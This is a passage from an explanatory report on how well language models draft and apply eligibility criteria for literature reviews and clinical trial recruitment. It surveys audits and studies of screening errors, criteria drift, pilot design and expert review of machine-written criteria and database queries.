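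The agreement scores are also weak evidence. A separate program converted each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it was to its nearest match in the other set. Even a system given the published criteria scored only 57% to 61% on inclusion criteria, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that half the criteria were wrong. "Lithium alone" and "lithium, alone or in combination" would probably be scored as close matches, although the first excludes a fifth of the relevant studies.

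Xie and colleagues checked the automatic scores against the judgement of eight annotators, who compared pairs of reports and chose the one with the better criteria. For exclusion criteria, the score agreed moderately well with the annotators' preferences (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). For inclusion criteria, the correlation was only 0.24, and the researchers treat the inclusion score as merely descriptive.

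A third system in the same study, ProtoMA, worked more like Elicit. It wrote criteria from the PICO elements and then screened titles and abstracts against those criteria. It kept only 49.0% of the relevant papers that its search had found. Bad criteria may have caused some of that loss, but Xie and colleagues did not run ProtoMA with the published criteria, so losses from drafting cannot be separated from losses from screening.

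Good criteria seem to matter when a model screens papers one stage at a time. *SciLitBench* (2026) reports that explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria improved F2 for title and abstract screening by 28.8% across 22 models. F2 combines recall and precision and gives recall more weight. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the small effect in *MetaSyn*, where the model had the PICO elements in both versions, and these already contained much of the information in the criteria.

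For patient records, the closest audit is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, from May 2026. A phenotype here is a definition that identifies patients with a particular condition from their health records. The researchers gave two leading models existing definitions of five phenotypes and asked them to write database queries to find the patients. Both models captured the broad logic from structured text but did much worse from a diagram alone. The researchers sorted the errors into seven categories.

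They concluded that the documentation was a bigger obstacle than the models' ability. Experts had already worked out and written down these definitions. A research question of one or two sentences leaves out much more, so drafting criteria from one is probably harder than this test suggests, and a better model would not necessarily solve the problem.

### When the published review is the answer key

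Elicit's audit treated the list of papers that each published review had included as the correct answer. This standard can count a reasonable criterion as a bad one. If the tool required randomised trials for the lithium question, only three of the review's 15 studies would pass, and the audit would attribute 12 false exclusions to a bad criterion. But the question left the choice of study design open, and many researchers who ask whether a drug works want only randomised trials, although this review team did not.

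Some of the errors that Elicit attributed to the criteria may have been of this sort. Having a second group of experts write criteria from the same 58 questions would have been a useful comparison. If their criteria had also excluded 3% of the published studies, the model's guesses would have been no worse than people's.

Whether the model misread the question or sensibly filled a gap matters less for sign-off than for judging the model. A researcher who wanted all kinds of study loses the same 12 papers either way.

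Criteria that experts write specifically for an audit have problems too. *WisPaper* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for academic papers that turns a question into a checklist the user can edit. To test the tool, the researchers had doctoral students write criteria for 2,777 real queries in ten disciplines, then compared the model's criteria with the students' by similarity of meaning, shared words and length.

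Some of the students' criteria leave out part of the question. One query is for papers on computing p-values in mixture models, but its only criterion requires methods for computing p-values and doesn't mention mixture models. Another is about using Raman spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by how they scatter light, for DNA sequencing. The students wrote two separate criteria for it, one requiring that the paper discuss or apply Raman spectroscopy and the other that it discuss or apply DNA sequencing. A paper that identified bacteria with Raman spectroscopy and sequenced their DNA in the usual way would meet both. If a model wrote a single criterion requiring Raman spectroscopy as the sequencing method, that criterion would be closer to what the researcher asked but could score lower for differing from the students' version.

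Reasonable alternatives make a model look worse than it is, but other features of these audits probably make it look better. The model's training data may include the published reviews and their criteria. Xie and colleagues kept the original reviews out of their systems' search results, but acknowledge that they could not check what was in the models' training data. A model trained on the lithium review might reproduce some of its criteria from memory, which it can't do for a review that hasn't been written.

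The questions in Elicit's test also came from finished reviews. A review team usually spends months deciding what to ask before it publishes, and the published question reflects those decisions. A researcher starting a project may type a much vaguer question, leaving more of those decisions to the model.

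## Errors that appear only when a criterion is applied to papers

An expert can approve a criterion that is correct and clearly worded and still get the wrong papers, because the expert and the model may disagree about what a word covers. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that required studies to come from the software industry. One language model rejected a study from Volvo Trucks because it didn't count a truck manufacturer as part of that industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. Rereading the rule wouldn't have revealed this difference, which appeared only when the model applied the rule to that paper.

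Elicit attributed half of its false exclusions to badly drafted criteria. Misreadings like this one may explain part of the other half, but Elicit didn't break that half down by cause.

### Disagreements between researchers and models in six reviews

Mäntylä and colleagues used six software engineering reviews with 1,044 papers in total, on topics such as time pressure, women's participation in open-source projects and AI for software testing. Researchers and at least two language models judged the same titles and abstracts by each review's criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini screened papers for all six reviews, without worked examples. The team then read every disagreement between a model and the researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause.

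The team measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the industry review, the models' combined decision matched the researcher's on 429 of 445 papers (96.4%). But the models and the researcher both rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on 84.4% even if the papers each accepted had been picked at random.

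(0.964 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.77

The six reported kappas range from 0.52, in the review on time pressure, to 0.77. The 0.71 reported for the review on generative AI in education looks wrong. The researchers included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23, which allows a kappa of at most 0.45, so the true range probably extends below 0.52.

| Cause of the disagreement | Relevant papers wrongly excluded | Irrelevant papers wrongly included | Total |
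|---|---|---|---|
| Model inferred a topic the abstract didn't support | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Topic was present but not the main focus | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Boundary of a term | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Information missing from the abstract | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Too much weight on a keyword | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Researchers' own mistake | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Criteria combined in the wrong way | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All causes | 49 | 59 | 108 |

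(The paper's text gives 32 for the first row and 18 for the third, but its detailed counts add up to 36 and 19.)

Disagreements over what a term covers mostly caused relevant papers to be excluded. Seven of the 12 exclusions came from the review on women in open source, where the models rejected papers on borderline cases of "participation" and "contribution". In the review on time pressure, a model didn't count security audits or user experience design as software development tasks. An expert who reads "software development task" in a draft has no reason to wonder whether the model would include security audits.

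More explicit wording doesn't always prevent such mistakes. One review looked for papers on using AI to test software and explicitly distinguished them from papers on testing AI systems, but both models still included several papers on testing AI systems. The review on women in open source also included a diabetes study because the patients' insulin delivery relied on open-source software.

Negative criteria caused another kind of error. One exclusion rule read "The task studied is not a software development task", and Gemini repeatedly gave a correct explanation followed by the wrong decision. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found the same problem in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it graded medical chat responses. One criterion required that a response not ask the user for more information. The model explained that a response did ask follow-up questions and therefore failed, then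 marked the criterion as met. An expert who checks only the explanations would miss these errors.

The four errors in combining criteria are even harder to see at sign-off, because each criterion was correct on its own. The review on time pressure accepted papers that met either of two inclusion criteria, but the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues found the four lost papers by having the model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary program code.

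### When one model's reading of "industry" let in 228 papers

The word "industry" also caused a large error, the opposite of the one in the Volvo case. Gemini treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that the study had taken place in industry. In the other reviews, the team had counted a paper as included if at least one model included it. Under that rule, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini would have included 228 of the 445 papers, compared with the researcher's 33, and kappa would have been 0.133. The team instead added Claude Haiku 4.5 and required all three models to include a paper, which reduced the number included to 43.

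The broad reading would have wasted a lot of reading time, but a kappa of 0.133 implies that the 228 papers included 32 of the researcher's 33. The stricter rule lost three of the 33 but left far fewer papers to read.

A team that expected a few dozen papers would notice if it got 228 and would probably ask why, but nobody is likely to notice that the Volvo study is missing. Requiring all three models to agree also left Gemini's misunderstanding uncorrected, and an expert who saw only the final 43 papers would have had no sign of it.

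### What clearer wording achieved

Huotala and colleagues tested whether better-written criteria would help models that misread them. They used seven published reviews, chosen because models had screened them badly or disagreed about their criteria. One researcher rewrote the criteria and another checked the changes. They expanded abbreviations, split compound rules, turned negative rules into positive ones and removed conditions that can't be judged from an abstract, such as the year of publication. They looked up vague terms in the published review and otherwise stayed close to the original wording. An expert who wanted only to make a draft clearer at sign-off would make much the same changes.

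Eight models then screened the same 448 papers under the old and the new criteria. Four came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6) and four from American ones (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 Beta, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. The average rose from 0.16 to 0.19.

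Recall improved under the rewritten criteria, from 0.12 to 0.17 with all papers pooled and from 0.32 to 0.37 with each review weighted equally. The average model missed 95 of 107 relevant papers under the original criteria and 89 under the rewritten ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for much of the gain, missing 21 fewer papers, while the other seven models averaged about three fewer. A broader measure that also reflects correct exclusions fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11.

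The clearest example of a compound rule came from a review on prototyping. A single exclusion criterion covered articles that described prototypes without considering methodology, articles that were not peer reviewed or not in English, and duplicates. Huotala and colleagues found that the models overlooked the language check when they had to give one answer for the whole criterion. Once "Written in English" became a separate rule, the models agreed on it perfectly.

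Huotala and colleagues take this as clear evidence for splitting compound criteria. But the models still disagreed about the remaining part, which concerned methodology. Their agreement on it was 0.416, compared with 0.475 on the original criterion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Splitting the criterion fixed the easy condition but showed that the hard one was still ambiguous, because someone still had to decide how much methodology an article needed.

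Splitting a criterion can also introduce an error if the tool requires a paper to pass every criterion, as Elicit does by default. Suppose an expert splits "Did the study measure depression or quality of life?" into two questions. A study that measured only depression meets the original criterion but fails one of the new ones. The expert should split conditions that must all hold but keep alternatives together unless the tool lets the user specify how to combine the answers.

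A review of minimum viable products (MVPs), the basic first versions that companies release to test demand, had a more serious problem. The review was about software, but one of its inclusion criteria, as it stood in the dataset, required that papers "not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs". Taken literally, this would keep the wrong papers. The researchers replaced it with a rule excluding non-software products, and agreement among the models rose from 0.138 to 0.750. Agreement on another rewritten criterion in the same review fell from 0.741 to 0.130, so rewriting can also make a criterion less clear. The models still found only 9% of the review's relevant papers.

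### What this means for an expert who edits only the wording

Huotala and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning of each criterion when they rewrote it. Deleting "alone" from the lithium draft would change its meaning, and in the earlier calculation the deletion restored all 20 lost studies. The small gain from rewriting therefore doesn't show that sign-off is useless. It suggests that an expert with limited time should check which papers a rule selects before polishing its wording.

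The result may also understate what clear wording can do, since the researchers picked reviews that had gone badly. The original reviewers may have made some decisions wrongly, or based some on more than the abstract. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting. But newer models alone didn't solve the problem. On a larger sample of 1,726 papers, the eight newer models lost an average of 59% of the relevant papers, compared with 49% for seven older ones.

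*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The study tested 11 models on three materials science topics, each with 200 to 440 expert-labelled papers. Seven models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 0.90 on every topic. One topic covered computer simulations, known as molecular dynamics, of water or ions moving through tiny pores. Whether a paper uses molecular dynamics is easier to settle than whether it concerns "participation" in open source.

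The experts in that study also labelled papers by the same written criteria that the models received, so unwritten rules were less likely to affect the answers. In older reviews, such as those Huotala and colleagues used, the reviewers may have settled many questions in conversation without writing down the answers. Both factors probably help explain why the results differ so much. Huotala and colleagues also found larger differences between reviews than between models, which suggests that a good score on one topic is weak evidence of a good score on another.

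Changing a criterion's meaning may not change the model's decisions. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of criteria for grading medical chat responses and left everything else the same. If the grading model had followed the criteria, it would have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. Another language model had written the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only by hand, so some may have been faulty. Grading chat responses also differs from screening papers. Still, an expert who corrects a criterion should rerun it on a paper that the old version got wrong, to check that the model follows the change.

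### How people's own criteria change

Often the expert hasn't yet decided where the boundary lies, whereas in the errors discussed so far, the expert knew and the model misplaced it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this problem. People need criteria to judge examples, but they change those criteria as they judge.

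In a study of a tool called EvalGen, nine practitioners who used language models at work checked how well a model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the outputs, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. This step closely resembles sign-off on draft eligibility criteria. The participants also graded individual outputs as good or bad, and the tool used those grades to choose automatic checks for each criterion.

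Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Participants viewed the finished checks much less favourably, giving an average score of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the checks matched their grades, with individual scores from 1 to 6. Shankar and colleagues found that confidence was low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria while they graded.

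Five participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with even one exception. The rule was easy to understand, but after seeing more outputs they wanted it to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

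Two people can also approve the same words and mean different things. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took it to mean that a company mentioned as "#Nike" shouldn't appear at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same automatic check, which looked only for the hashtag character and so suited only the second participant. Likewise, two experts may approve "adults with bipolar disorder" and never discover that they disagree about whether to include studies that mix bipolar and other patients.

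Several participants realised they needed to see examples before settling on criteria. One said the tool should "enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The study is small and concerns model outputs rather than research papers, so it can't show how often review teams change their criteria. But eligibility rules also depend on borderline cases that nobody can list in advance, so similar changes seem likely.

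Drift isn't always an improvement. Some participants loosened their rules to fit what the model produced, and one twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An expert who keeps seeing a model include weak studies may come to accept them too.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) later tried to measure such changes in standards. The same people rated research ideas in two waves, both of which included a control idea. The researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea from that person's other second-wave ratings. A review team could borrow this method by judging a few early papers again at the end, without looking at the first decisions. If the decisions differ, the team's standards have probably changed.

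When a criterion changes partway through screening, an earlier step can also keep applying the old version. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used automated screening to find 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models, out of more than 1.1 million. The first filter was trained on a stricter definition, which required the test to be the paper's main contribution. The final rules also allowed papers that released a test alongside a new method. Because the first filter passed only about the top 15% of papers each month, it may have removed some that the final rules would have accepted.

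Wang checked 100 of the included papers and found that 99 were eligible. This shows that few ineligible papers got in, but not how many eligible papers the filter removed. Wang also checked three groups of discarded records, and still warns that the process may have missed eligible papers before the final stage. A team that changes its criteria should rerun every earlier step that used them.

### Choosing papers for a pilot

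Pilot screening lets the expert see borderline papers before the full run. A random sample is the simplest choice, but it may contain few or no relevant papers. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen 2,533 records on a method of extracting lithium, the model classified 15 (0.59%) as relevant. A random pilot of 100 records would have about a 55% chance of missing all 15.

Models are now cheap enough to avoid this problem. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol can screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41. A team can therefore try the draft criteria on the whole collection and use the results only to choose which papers the expert reads. The expert's time, rather than the cost of running the model, then limits the pilot.

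Mäntylä and colleagues recommend starting with papers on which models disagree. If one model includes a paper and another excludes it, one of them must be wrong. Their explanations may also reveal a boundary that the expert hadn't considered, as in the Volvo case. Another option is to ask the models for a probability instead of a yes or no, and start with papers near 0.5. The models rarely give exactly 0.5, but answers of 0.3 and 0.7 are fairly common and may mark borderline cases. Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much their recommendations help.

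Comparing the models criterion by criterion is also useful. In the tests by Huotala and colleagues, agreement on rules about the paper's language ranged from 0.911 to 1.000. Agreement was only 0.259 on a rule that excluded papers which mentioned the prioritisation of technical debt (the future work created by shortcuts in software) without focusing on it. An expert with limited time would learn more from reading papers on which the models disagree about the technical debt rule than from checking the language rules again.

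Asking for separate answers can lower recall if the tool also uses them to make the final decision. Mäntylä and colleagues advise using program code to combine the answers, but Huotala and colleagues later found that this lowered average recall from 0.41 to 0.38. A team could use separate answers in the pilot to find unclear rules, then test both ways of making the overall decision before the full run.

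Finding an ambiguous criterion doesn't settle what it should mean. Han and Kim had five models grade texts, identified the criteria on which the models disagreed most, and asked one of the five to rewrite those criteria. On one of three datasets, agreement among the models rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The model that rewrote the criteria had no information about how the human graders had interpreted them. Han and Kim recommend using disagreements among models to find unclear criteria and human judgements to resolve them.

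In the lithium review, for example, the models might disagree about the 1974 trial in which few of the patients had bipolar depression. The expert would have to decide whether such mixed groups count and could then add the answer to the rule. Rerunning the revised rule on that trial would show whether the decision has changed. The rule would then need testing on mixed-group studies from outside the pilot, because it may be too specific if it works only on the paper that prompted the edit.

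### What a pilot can still miss

A pilot that checks only the papers the models disagree on misses mistakes that all the models share. In the tests by Huotala and colleagues, the models mostly agreed with one another but still missed an average of 47% of the relevant papers per review. If every model excludes lithium studies with mixed groups of patients, none of those studies will appear on the list of disagreements. The pilot therefore also needs some papers that all the models excluded, along with a varied set of known relevant studies.

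Some borderline cases will not come up in the pilot because none of its papers involve them. If only one study in the collection combined lithium with a particular drug, the expert may never have to consider that combination. An abstract may also omit the fact needed to decide whether a paper is eligible. Mäntylä and colleagues found that researchers tended to keep such papers for a closer look, while the models more often excluded them. If the pilot shows this pattern, the team can tell the model to keep uncertain papers, but the abstracts will still lack the missing information.

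The pilot result also applies only to the model that the team tested. Gemini and the other models applied "industry" so differently that a pilot with one would have been of little use in predicting the decisions of the others. If the provider updates the model between the pilot and the full run, it may classify some papers differently under the same approved wording, and the team would need to repeat at least the borderline cases.

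## What experts change when they are given machine-made criteria

The closest record of experts correcting machine-made criteria comes from patient selection for clinical trials. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, researchers at Columbia University logged the changes that ten clinical research coordinators made to a computer's reading of trial eligibility criteria. Coordinators know what such criteria are for because they search hospital records for patients who might join a trial. *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying* (Fang, Idnay and colleagues, 2022) describes the study and the system it used, Criteria2Query 2.0.

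The trials' investigators wrote the criteria, and Criteria2Query only turned their text into a database query. The coordinators could therefore compare each item with the original sentence, whereas an expert who approves machine-drafted criteria may have only a short research question to compare them with.

### From trial text to a list of patients

The system picked out the medical concepts in the text and matched each one to an entry in a standard vocabulary, because hospital databases store codes rather than phrases. It then identified which concepts a word like "without" or "except" applied to, and converted values and times to a fixed format, so that "III or higher" became "≥ 3". It combined the results into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and ran it on patient records.

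Before the query ran, users could drop a criterion, delete a concept, add one that the system had missed, or search the vocabulary to replace a wrong match. The system then listed the patients it found, with their age, gender and race, and users could edit again. The list would show if a query returned nobody, but it had no clinical details for checking whether the patients met the criteria.

Some errors had causes that users were unlikely to guess. In "Known history of autoimmune disease except prior thyroiditis", the system didn't apply "except" to thyroiditis until the researchers added a full stop at the end. On a set of COVID-19 trials, Criteria2Query 2.0 got the negation right for 92.4% of concepts, up from 77.6% in the first version.

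### Ten coordinators and five Alzheimer's trials

Fang and colleagues chose five Alzheimer's trials with moderately complicated criteria. The system recognised about 20 to 35 concepts in each trial. Each coordinator watched a tutorial and then corrected the system's output for two trials picked at random. The researchers collected 19 evaluations but analysed only 10, because seven people didn't finish and two evaluations seemed to come from people who had already taken part.

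| Change | Average per trial | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a concept | 5.35 | 5.82 |
| Added a concept | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| Updated a concept | 1.55 | 1.93 |
| Selected which criteria to use | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Deleted every concept in a criterion | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| All changes | 9.90 | Not reported |

The coordinators made an average of 9.9 changes per trial, so they didn't simply accept the machine-made criteria. But the amount of editing varied widely. The 20 sessions had an average of 5.35 deletions with a standard deviation of 5.82, so at least one session must have had 12 or more deletions, and several probably had hardly any.

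Some changes fixed plain misreadings. The system recognised only "mood" in "mood stabilizer", a type of drug, and matched it to the wrong concept. One coordinator deleted the match and added the right one, which the log would presumably count as one deletion and one addition. The system also matched "major medical disorder" to "mental disorder". If that were an exclusion criterion, the query would exclude psychiatric patients and include people with serious physical illnesses. Another coordinator added "mixed dementia" after noticing that the system had skipped "mixed type".

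Experts deleted many concepts that the system had read correctly. One coordinator removed "Caregiver", which can't be looked up in a patient database, and "under standard treatment", which was too broad to be useful. Fang and colleagues think that vague or uninformative concepts explain much of the deleting. The 5.35 deletions therefore include many concepts removed for being unhelpful, and the study doesn't separate these from the ones removed because the system had made an error.

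The coordinators also disagreed with one another. One trial excluded people with a "contraindication to acitretin such as osteoporosis, hypoalbuminaemia" (acitretin is a drug, and hypoalbuminaemia is a low level of a blood protein). Some coordinators deleted the two examples as too specific, while others kept them. Osteoporosis is common in old age, so in an Alzheimer's trial this choice could change the list of candidates considerably. Fang and colleagues treat the disagreement as useful flexibility, since different sites may want different queries. A systematic review should have one set of criteria, so there the same disagreement would make the selection of studies depend on who approved the criteria.

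### Nobody checked the edits

Fang and colleagues didn't assess whether the coordinators' changes were correct or count the errors that remained. A coordinator who fixed all six errors in a query and made four changes out of personal preference would log ten changes, the same number as one who fixed ten of 20 errors.

Some edits may have introduced errors. For "Severe liver and kidney dysfunction", one coordinator added the concepts "liver finding" and "kidney disease", neither of which specifies severity. The trial defined severe dysfunction by blood test results above certain limits, and Fang and colleagues list those tests among the concepts that people deleted as unimportant at that stage. A query that excluded everyone with any liver finding would exclude far more patients than the investigators intended. It might still be a reasonable shortcut for a first pass, but confirming that would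 require comparing it with a correct query.

On a five-point scale, the coordinators' average satisfaction with the system's output was 4.0 before editing and 4.1 afterwards. With ten coordinators, a one-point increase from one person would account for that difference. They made about ten changes per trial yet were nearly as satisfied with the uncorrected version, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

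The researchers could have used the logs to count how many coordinators fixed a known error such as "mood", which would have been more useful. About four coordinators worked on each trial, and all of them started from the same machine output. The researchers mention one coordinator who fixed "mood" but don't report what the others did with the same phrase.

### Deleting a concept and noticing a missing one

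Coordinators deleted about three concepts for every one they added. This may be because people find it easier to remove what they see than to notice what is missing, or because the system extracted many useless concepts and missed only a few important ones. Adding a concept also took more work, because coordinators had to find the right term in the vocabulary, and the search function got the lowest satisfaction score of any feature (3.6). One coordinator asked for a way to add a new criterion, so the interface probably didn't make that easy.

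The coordinators who added concepts had the investigators' text, and anyone comparing it with the list could see that "mixed type" had no match. An expert reading the lithium draft would have no such text to show that the condition about depression was missing. Experts are therefore likely to add concepts less often at sign-off than the coordinators did in this study, and some of the missing conditions will matter.

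Deletions are usually safer than other changes. When a query requires every condition, removing one can only enlarge the pool, which adds reading time but excludes nobody. Deleting one of several alternatives, however, can exclude eligible patients. If a trial accepts patients with Alzheimer's disease or mixed dementia, deleting "mixed dementia" excludes the patients who have it.

### More experience, more changes

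Coordinators made more changes if they had worked longer in clinical research, had at least a year's experience with Alzheimer's studies, or had searched for trial candidates before. For one trial, they made only about six changes on average. All four people who worked on it had less than six months' experience in Alzheimer's research, and three had never searched for candidates.

This could mean that experts catch errors that novices miss. Experts may also have firmer views about which criteria are worth searching for. Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that people with a background in the disease know better which criteria are practical for screening, but they didn't measure this. People who had never searched for candidates tended to simplify the output and avoid looking up the proper medical concepts. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with ten participants, was too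 small to test any of these differences.

A short list of edits is weak evidence that the machine-generated criteria were good. A newcomer who changes little may have found little wrong, or may not know enough to object. Experience with the disease also differs from experience with databases, so a psychiatrist might know the older lithium trials well but not know how a code for "mood" got into the query.

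### When language models write the query

The next version of Criteria2Query replaced much of the earlier system with GPT-4. Park, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria2Query 3.0*, report that it extracted concepts well, with an F1 of 0.891 on 518 concepts from 20 trials. The queries were less reliable. Two evaluators found 29 errors in the SQL for five trials, and the largest group (10 of the 29) were logic errors. A query with such an error might require two conditions when the criterion accepts either one.

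Those two evaluators were looking for errors, so their count doesn't show how many a busy coordinator would notice. GPT-4 also explained each query, and three evaluators rated the explanations highly for coherence (4.70) and usefulness (4.37). But the researchers had already corrected those queries. The ratings therefore don't answer the probably more important question of whether an explanation of a faulty query would alert the reader or reassure them.

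Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, come closer to comparing experts' judgments of a query with how it performs. They used GPT-4 to write queries for seven well-known trials. Two experts in medicine and databases rated the queries from 1 to 4, giving them 3.99 for correct SQL, 3.89 for fitting the database and 3.19 for matching the meaning of the criteria. GPT-4 rated its own queries higher for meaning, at 3.53.

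The researchers then ran the queries for four criteria from three of those trials on the records of nearly five million patients at a hospital in Seoul. They compared the patients the queries found with those found by reference definitions from an American COVID-19 research collaboration. Their main measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of patients in both groups by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match.

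| Criterion | Jaccard index | Share of the reference patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 | 81% or 100% |
| Uncontrolled hypertension | 0.18 | About 22% or 48% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 | 3% |
| Pregnancy | 0 | None |

(The last column follows from the Jaccard index and a second measure, the share of the smaller group that also appears in the larger one. Two rows have two possible values because Lee and colleagues don't report which group was smaller.)

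The type 2 diabetes query missed about 97% of the reference patients. Lee and colleagues think it probably left out many of the narrower codes under the general diagnosis. But every patient it returned belonged in the reference group, so an expert reading the results would have found no errors in them. The best clue would have been the total number of patients returned, if the expert knew roughly how many diabetic patients the hospital had.

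The effect of a failed query depends on whether the trial uses the criterion to include or exclude patients. If the trial requires type 2 diabetes, the query loses nearly all the candidates. Drug trials usually exclude pregnant patients, so a query that finds none of them would leave them all in the pool.

Lee and colleagues don't give the experts' scores for these four criteria separately, so the experts may have marked the diabetes query down. The study does show that an average of 3.19 out of 4 is compatible with very poor results on some criteria. Lee and colleagues also write that running queries on synthetic records exposed technical faults that were "invisible to manual review", such as mismatched data types. Those faults at least make a query fail, whereas the diabetes query ran and returned diabetic patients.

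Software can do part of the checking. In a larger test of eight models on 19 trials, Lee and colleagues used a program to look for medical codes that didn't exist, belonged to the wrong category or were placeholders, and found an error rate of 32.7%. Current models should do better, but experts shouldn't have to look up codes in any case. Their time is better used checking whether the codes cover what the trial means by "type 2 diabetes".

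With more recent models, the fact that a query runs is an even weaker sign of its quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* reports that, in the test of five phenotype definitions, every query from OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran after minor fixes, including those written from diagrams alone, which were rated much lower.

### Rules that no expert reads

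Experts can correct a rule only if the system shows it to them. In *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of language models in trial recruitment, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe the usual process as leaving "little room for expert intervention and feedback". Experts review only the selected patients, just before contacting them, so they never see the patients a bad rule excluded.

*Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial screening tool that 30 American research sites tested. A language model reads the trial's title and criteria and writes one new rule, the "relevance criterion", which usually names the main disease. For each patient, the tool retrieves the page of the medical record that best matches this rule, and GPT-4o decides from that page whether the patient meets it. Patients who do not meet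 it are not assessed further.

The paper describes no step at which a person reads the relevance criterion. The model is instructed to write a rule "lenient enough to not miss any relevant patient", which should prevent most serious errors. But it is also instructed to give a single condition, which could cause errors in a trial that accepts patients with either of two diseases.

Callies and colleagues decided against asking experts to refine the criteria because that wouldn't scale to many trials. They also decided against letting a model refine them, because changing carefully written rules could have unintended consequences. The relevance criterion carries some of the same risk, since a model writes it and it determines who gets assessed at all.

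Users of the tool could confirm or correct the later assessments. When the model judged that a patient met an exclusion criterion, the labels that the researchers derived from users' decisions agreed only 59% of the time. When it judged that the patient didn't meet one, they almost always agreed. Callies and colleagues suggest that coordinators are reluctant to rule anyone out without investigating further. Coordinators might also have questioned some of the relevance check's exclusions if they had seen them. The tool's reported accuracy of 87% comes from feedback on the later assessments, so it probably leaves out patients whom the relevance criterion wrongly removed.

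Review is possible in other systems but gets little emphasis. In *EC2Seq2Sql*, from 2026, one model condenses the eligibility criteria into a structured pattern with seven fields, and a user enters that pattern in a web form for GPT-4 to turn into SQL. The user could check the pattern at that point.

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires researchers conducting literature reviews to confirm an agent's "screening guidance" before screening starts. The agent writes this guidance after the researcher approves the criteria, basing it on the review's aims and up to 200 of the records. The guidance defines terms, lists kinds of paper to include or exclude and sets rules for close calls, and the researcher can edit it. It spells out some of the boundaries that a bare criterion leaves to the model, such as what counts as "industry".

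Xue and colleagues don't report what researchers changed in the guidance. In two trial projects, researchers reversed three exclusions from a search that returned 2,241 records on human–computer interaction and four from a search that returned 3,000 on biomedicine. The researchers checked flagged and sampled decisions rather than every exclusion, so the true number of false exclusions could be much higher. All four biomedical papers were evaluations involving exams, so the guidance itself may have been too narrow. Xue and colleagues leave the effect on "review effort and decision quality" to future work.

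### Does expert wording select better patients?

One study, *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* (Beattie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2024), measured the results of expert guidance on how to apply fixed criteria, rather than of expert changes to the criteria. The researchers gave a model 13 criteria and the records of diabetic patients. In one version people wrote tips for judging each criterion, and in the other GPT-4 wrote them.

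| Model and form of answer | Accuracy with human guidance | Accuracy with GPT-4's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, structured answer | 80.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | 77.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4, structured answer | 86.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Human guidance helped a great deal in three of the four comparisons, with much larger gains than the one Huotala and colleagues got from rewording criteria. But the people who wrote the guidance tried it on 20 patients, compared the model's answers with the correct ones and revised it until it worked. Beattie and colleagues describe no such revision for GPT-4's guidance, so the gap between the two may reflect practice on real cases as much as human expertise.

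The last row, where the human advantage almost disappeared, is the most relevant to current models, most of which can reason before they answer. But the GPT-4 tests covered only 40 patients, and the criteria were common ones such as alcohol abuse or a recent heart attack. A model is less likely to interpret an unusual rule the way a particular research team meant it.

### A correction can go wrong too

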